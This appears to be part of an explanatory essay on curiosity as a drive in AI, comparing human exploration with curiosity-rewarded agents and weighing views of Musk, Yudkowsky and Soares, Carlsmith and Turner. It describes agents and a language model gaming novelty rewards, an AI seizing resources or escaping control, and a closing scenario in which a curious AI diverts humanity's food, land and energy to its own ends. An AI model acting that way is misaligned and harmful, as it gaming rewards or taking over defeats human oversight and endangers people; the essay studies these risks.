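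The same definition helps explain why the APT agents had the lowest entropy of all the trained agents, although their reward was meant to increase it. Their reward depended on everything in view, so a tree in a slightly different place counted as something new, but the researchers ignored such details when they measured entropy. Lidayan and colleagues compare this attraction to meaningless variety with the noisy-TV problem. Human players already know that the exact position of a tree rarely matters.

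### What the agents lack

The comparison is unequal because the agents started with no prior knowledge, while the human players already knew that trees provide wood and that hungry characters need food. More than half of the adults and three quarters of the children had also played Minecraft. Lidayan and colleagues found that Minecraft experience didn't have a large effect on performance, perhaps because the knowledge that helped was more general.

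Prior knowledge also helps people ignore noise. An adult recognises static immediately because they already know there is nothing to learn from it, whereas a new agent has to discover this from its own errors. Infants are a fairer comparison because they have much less experience. The infant experiments are encouraging, but they used short, simple displays, and the infants sat on a caregiver's lap with nothing else to explore.

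Human boredom also differs from boredom in Schmidhuber's agents, where it is only the absence of reward. In people, it is the unpleasant state of wanting a satisfying activity but being unable to engage in one. *Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task* names two main causes: a situation that seems to have no meaning or value, and a poor match between what a task demands and what a person can give it. The first should drive people away from static, however unpredictable it is, while an agent rewarded for surprise has no such reaction.

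But boredom doesn't necessarily lead people towards learning. According to the review *Boredom and curiosity*, boredom arises mostly when there is too little stimulation, as in an empty room or during repetitive work. Someone in that situation may welcome any change, including a random one. This may partly explain why some participants kept visiting the 50 random pictures after they had found the best goal, since the alternative was to repeat a route they already knew.

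People also get help from each other. De Boer and colleagues describe a study of infants playing with their caregivers, in which pointing that got a spoken reply was associated with larger vocabularies later, and pointing that got no reply with smaller ones. Adults also choose most of what a young child sees and can tell an older child that something isn't worth the time. The agents in Crafter had no such help. Guidance can also mislead, though. When Ten and colleagues told people to learn about all four families, the instruction led them to spend time on the random one.

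People may guide their exploration partly by setting their own goals. Lidayan and colleagues recorded what players said aloud while playing and found that children who more often stated a goal, such as getting some stone, also achieved more. The correlation was 0.8, but it came from only ten children, and those who were doing well may have had more goals to talk about.

People are therefore a good standard for how much an explorer can discover from little experience, and curious agents still fall well short of it. Human behavior is a weaker guide to which reward an agent should have, because no single measure explains what people do in all these experiments, and much of their resistance to noise may come from knowledge, boredom and other people rather than from curiosity itself. An agent that copied human curiosity perfectly but lacked these supports might still spend a long time seeking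 random novelty, for example by changing television channels.

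## What has been argued about curiosity in advanced AI?

Writers on advanced AI disagree about whether it would be curious and whether people should want it to be. The entrepreneur Elon Musk thinks a very curious AI would preserve humanity because people are interesting. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person, would most likely lack human-like curiosity. Both positions come from reasoning about minds in general rather than from experiments with curious agents.

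### Musk's case for a curious AI

In April 2023, while announcing a planned system called TruthGPT, Elon Musk told the television host Tucker Carlson that an AI with a wish to understand the universe probably wouldn't wipe out humanity, since people are an interesting part of it (Fox News, *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson to discuss dangers of AI*). By July he had a company, xAI, whose stated purpose was to understand the universe. Fortune (2023) reports him saying that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking", because "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity".

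Musk still held this view in 2026. In an interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson, broadcast on 20 October, he doubted that people could control digital minds with a million times the total intelligence of living ones. He compared people's future position to that of chimpanzees, which can't give humans orders, though humans mostly leave them alone in the forest. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), he hoped that AI would seek the truth and stay curious, and thought a curious AI might prefer to see humanity go on developing and reach other planets.

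An edited translation of the interview, 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), includes more of Musk's reasoning about truth. His example is HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which is ordered to deliver its crew but also to hide the mission's purpose from them, and resolves the conflict by killing them. The site's summary adds that a curious AI would value human civilisation as a specimen of evolution.

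In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that an AI's curiosity about people would not necessarily be good for them. He points out that scientists are curious about fruit flies, but the flies rarely benefit. An AI that found people interesting might find their suffering more interesting than their happiness. It might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group, or keep people in tanks and poke at them to see what happens.

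How interesting an AI finds people also depends on what its curiosity measures. Suppose each word of an autobiography carries 10 bits of surprisal. A 100,000-word book then carries a million bits, but a 33,600-pixel screen of static, at one bit per pixel, exceeds that in 30 frames. An AI that maximised surprisal would therefore have little use for authors. One that maximised information gain would ignore the static, but it would learn less from people as it came to understand them. It would also have to compare them with everything else it could study using the same land and energy, such as a society of other AIs, which might be harder to predict than a human one.

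Musk may mean something closer to human curiosity, which is directed at what is important, but he would then need to give a reason to expect an AI to have it. According to 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈：人类文明将何去何从？* (2026), he also proposed, in an interview that Tablet magazine released on 1 December 2026, that AI could maximise the freedom of action of humanity as a whole. An AI with that aim would have a reason to look after people even if it found them uninteresting.

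### Boredom as a human value

Yudkowsky argued against expecting human-style curiosity long before Musk made his proposal. In his essay *In Praise of Boredom*, published on 18 January 2009 according to MinibearRex (2013), he observes that human boredom is oddly selective. People don't want to get bored with breathing or thinking, although both are repetitive. They do get bored with playing the same level of a video game again and again, even if the colours of the pixels change slightly.

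An agent with a count bonus on exact screens can't judge which differences matter, since it counts a screen as new when a shade changes slightly. Yudkowsky imagines aliens like this. Their civilisation would seem full of variety to them, but a human visitor would see the same thing happening over and over.

The essay also explains why an efficient AI need not share the human taste for variety. People evolved to like novelty because this made them explore, but they now value novelty for its own sake. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would still explore to find better ways to make them and to gather materials. As it found fewer improvements, it would spend less time searching and more time repeating the best method it had found, and nothing in its goal would make the repetition unpleasant.

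One could reply that every efficient searcher has to leave a place it has exhausted, so some kind of boredom should appear in any capable mind. Yudkowsky can accept this and still keep his conclusion. Such a searcher moves on only while it expects to find something better elsewhere, but a person who had found the best possible game would probably still want to play another one eventually.

### Curiosity as a calculation

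Yudkowsky and Soares return to the subject in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book, they argue that building superintelligence with current methods would kill everyone. In the supplement, they dispute a hope much like Musk's, that a smart enough AI would inevitably come to care about things people value, including discovery.

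Yudkowsky and Soares accept that any capable AI would investigate things it didn't understand. They deny that it would need to enjoy doing so, because it could calculate the value of information instead:

value of information = expected result of deciding after finding out − expected result of deciding now

Suppose an agent can open one of two doors, and 100 points are equally likely to be behind either. It earns 50 points on average if it guesses and 100 if it knows which door to open, so it should sacrifice up to 50 points to find out. The answer contains only 1 bit of information. A tile on a wall with a fixed random pattern contains 4 bits, but learning them is worth nothing unless some decision depends on the tile's pattern.

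One objection is that discoveries often turn out to be useful in ways nobody foresaw. In the supplement's example, a curious person digs up an odd patch of dirt for no good reason and finds treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI could study past cases and learn which sorts of anomaly tend to be worth investigating. It might always investigate a strange squawking in the bathroom, but look into discoloured ground only when that took little effort. They expect this to work better than human curiosity, which evolved long before science. For most of history, people were satisfied with an angry Thor as an explanation of lightning, and students today are often bored by the mathematics that explains it properly.

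They therefore think a superintelligence would most likely use calculation in place of curiosity, and that an AI that started with a curiosity drive might replace that drive with calculation. They compare adding such a drive to taking a drug that makes opening car doors delightful. The drug wouldn't improve anyone's shopping trips, and might leave them opening and closing the door without going anywhere, much like an agent that keeps pressing a channel button.

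The suggestion that an AI might replace its own curiosity fits poorly with another argument in the supplement. In that argument, an AI that wants only to fill the universe with titanium cubes refuses to turn itself into a happy AI because the change would mean fewer cubes, even though it correctly predicts that it would be glad of the change afterwards. By the same reasoning, an AI that valued learning for its own sake would refuse to give it up. Replacement is plausible only if the AI values curiosity only as a means to something else, or doesn't endorse the drive on reflection.

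This matters for Musk's proposal because he wants the AI's main purpose to be understanding the universe. Value of information filters out trivia according to how much a fact helps the AI achieve its goals. If the AI's final goal is knowledge, every tile has some value, and whether the AI prefers tiles or laws depends on how the goal measures knowledge. The supplement gives a good reason to think that an AI with some other goal would ignore static and random tiles, but much less reassurance about an AI built to be maximally curious.

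Yudkowsky and Soares also don't claim certainty. They allow that language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as people did. In a footnote, they add that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts about information, which very probably wouldn't match human curiosity.

### Does strange curiosity have to be dangerous?

An AI might end up with strange instincts, such as a fondness for cataloguing random patterns. Yudkowsky and Soares regard motives of this sort as a route to catastrophe once an AI is powerful enough. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, disputes part of that argument. He agrees that alien motives are a problem in a system that pursues long-term outcomes extremely hard, but he thinks developers should aim for AIs that follow instructions safely, and that such AIs could have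 quite strange motives.

Carlsmith thinks safety depends most on whether an AI rejects options for going rogue, such as seizing resources or escaping control. By this reasoning, an AI could find random patterns fascinating and still be safe if it refused to take over a power station to produce more of them. Carlsmith offers a comparison with image classifiers, which can make mistakes no person would. This suggests that they recognise objects differently from people, but they are still reliable enough for many practical uses.

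Carlsmith concedes that an AI with some long-term aims might find a harmful plan that its rules against rogue behaviour don't quite cover, and that strange motives make it harder for people to predict what an AI will do in a new situation. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to refuse power, although he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that it could work.

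His argument offers little support for a maximally curious AI. Such an AI would pursue one outcome as hard as it could, and he agrees that alien motives are a problem in that case. To keep an AI safe, he would rely on its refusal to do certain things, while Musk would rely on what it finds interesting.

### A reward is not yet a goal

All these arguments are about what an AI wants, whereas the experiments with games and mazes show what happens when an algorithm trains a policy on a curiosity reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues against assuming that an AI wants the reward it was trained on.

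Alex Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. If the task is eating pizza, a reward optimizer would rather receive the reward and go without pizza than eat pizza and receive nothing. Many people expect very capable trained systems to be reward optimizers, but Turner disagrees. During training, the reward determines which behaviour becomes more likely. The trained network does whatever training has built into it, which may not include pursuing the reward.

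Suppose an algorithm trains an agent in a building without televisions, using prediction error as the reward. The agent might learn the habit of going through doors it hasn't opened. If someone then stopped the training and moved the agent to a building with a television, this habit would lead it past the screen to the next unopened door. An agent that tried to maximize reward would recognise the screen as the best source of prediction error and stay in front of it.

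Pathak and colleagues' Mario agent behaved somewhat like an agent with habits. Its skills persisted without the curiosity reward that had produced them, and it got further on a new level when it received no additional curiosity training there than when it did. The agent may still have desired novelty, because either a habit of running or a desire for new scenery would lead it to run through an unfamiliar level.

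Turner's argument doesn't rule out agents getting stuck on a source of novelty that is present during training. The agents that got stuck at televisions met them while they were still learning. Each press of the button earned a reward and made the next press more likely, so they could get stuck without wanting anything. The language model that learned to ramble after its answers, because new four-word sequences earned a reward, may likewise have picked up the habit without caring about novelty.

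Turner also limits the claim to model-free policy-gradient training, which adjusts a policy directly and doesn't plan with a model of the world. AIXI and the ideal knowledge-seeking agents instead calculate the reward each plan would bring and choose the best plan, so reward is their goal by definition. The arguments about delusion boxes therefore apply to these ideal planners, but applying them to a trained network requires a further argument.

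Critics reply that training could supply that step by itself. Suppose a developer trains a network on thousands of games with different scoring rules and gives it its score as an input. A network that learned to work out what earns points in each game and plan how to get them would outscore one with fixed habits. The training algorithm would still be model-free, but it would have produced a planner that pursues reward. How often this happens is an empirical question and may differ between systems.

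An AI's goals can turn out better or worse than the reward it was trained on. It might learn a good habit, such as testing its own explanations, from a flawed curiosity reward, or learn something worse from a perfect reward. A developer who wants an AI to value understanding therefore has to choose the right reward and also examine what the AI does in situations unlike its training.

### Curiosity learned from people

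Developers train current language models mainly on human text and on rewards for completing tasks, with novelty bonuses at most a small addition. If such a model's output includes a good question about an odd result, the model most likely learned to do this from text in which scientists do the same.

Training a model to imitate people might give Musk more of what he wants than a curiosity reward would. A model that learned from how people write about discovery could also learn their sense that a law of motion matters more than the pattern on a tile, and it would have no built-in reason to prefer static. But it could also pick up human weaknesses, and the experiment with 50 random pictures suggests that these include a taste for pointless variety.

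Musk himself seems to worry about AI imitating what people write. 虎嗅网's summary of the Isaacson interview includes the concern that an AI might internalise hostility from stories in which machines wake up and destroy humanity. If stories can have that effect, what people write about curiosity may matter as much as any curiosity reward.

Imitated curiosity might not survive later training. Training with a maths checker rewards only the correct final answer, so a model under pressure to answer reliably could learn to ignore interesting side questions. Models' answers also become less varied during this kind of training, which suggests that curiosity could fade too, though a model can give similar answers to one question and still explore new topics when it has the chance. A model's enthusiastic prose alone doesn't show whether it would investigate anything without being asked.

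Research skill and judgement about what is worth researching may also develop at different speeds. A maths checker can verify an answer but can't assess whether the question was worth asking. Training on task rewards could therefore make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at choosing them. Such a model might produce many correct results but have no good way to distinguish deep results from trivial ones.

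### Why a drive to learn might lead to theory

A theory lets you predict more than any collection of facts does. Someone who learns a law of motion can predict how every falling object will move, including those nobody has looked at yet, whereas memorising a tile only lets you predict that tile. An AI with limited memory couldn't store every fact separately, so to predict as much of the world as possible it would have to look for laws. Schmidhuber's compression progress directly rewards finding them.

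Even an AI that merely wanted to collect facts might study optics to build a telescope, depending on how far ahead it planned. Suppose it gains 4 bits per step from an endless wall of random tiles. It could instead study for 1,000 steps, gaining nothing, and then read tiles k times faster. With a discount factor γ, studying first is the better plan if

k · γ¹⁰⁰⁰ > 1

| Discount factor γ | How much faster the telescope must be |
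|---|---|
| 0.99 | About 23,000 times |
| 0.999 | 2.7 times |
| 0.9999 | 1.1 times |

The curiosity agents in the game experiments typically looked only a few hundred steps ahead, so they had little reason to acquire knowledge that would only become useful later. A far-sighted AI would accept a long period of study for a modest improvement. It would also have more than one use for what it learned, because the same physics helps with telescopes, computers and power supplies. On this view, stuck agents are a poor guide to advanced AI because they are too short-sighted to discover how theory is useful.

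### Why it might settle for cheap facts

The opposing argument is that the basic laws of a world may fit in a short program, while its details can go on almost without limit. If all the laws together came to a million bits, an AI could gain as much information from a wall of 250,000 random tiles at four bits each. Once it knew the laws, it could gain more information only from the random details.

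The AI with the telescope would also give up optics once better telescopes took more steps to build than they saved. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar pattern in an AI that wants to eat the tastiest cheesecake. It might use up a whole galaxy trying every plausible recipe, then turn all the other galaxies it can reach into cheesecake made from the best recipe. An AI that wanted facts could search just as thoroughly for the easiest source of them, and its early years would look like a period of great scientific progress.

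An advanced AI driven by curiosity might create its own novelty, and better theories of the world would make it better at this. If its reward covered the current state of the world, it could repeatedly shuffle cards and look at them. If it were rewarded for compression, it could encrypt data and later reveal the key.

These two cases can describe the same AI at different times, if it seeks theory first and easily obtained facts afterwards. People would then be safest early on, while the AI was still working out how minds and societies behave. Later it would compare people with the tiles, and the food, land and energy that people need could go into building another wall.
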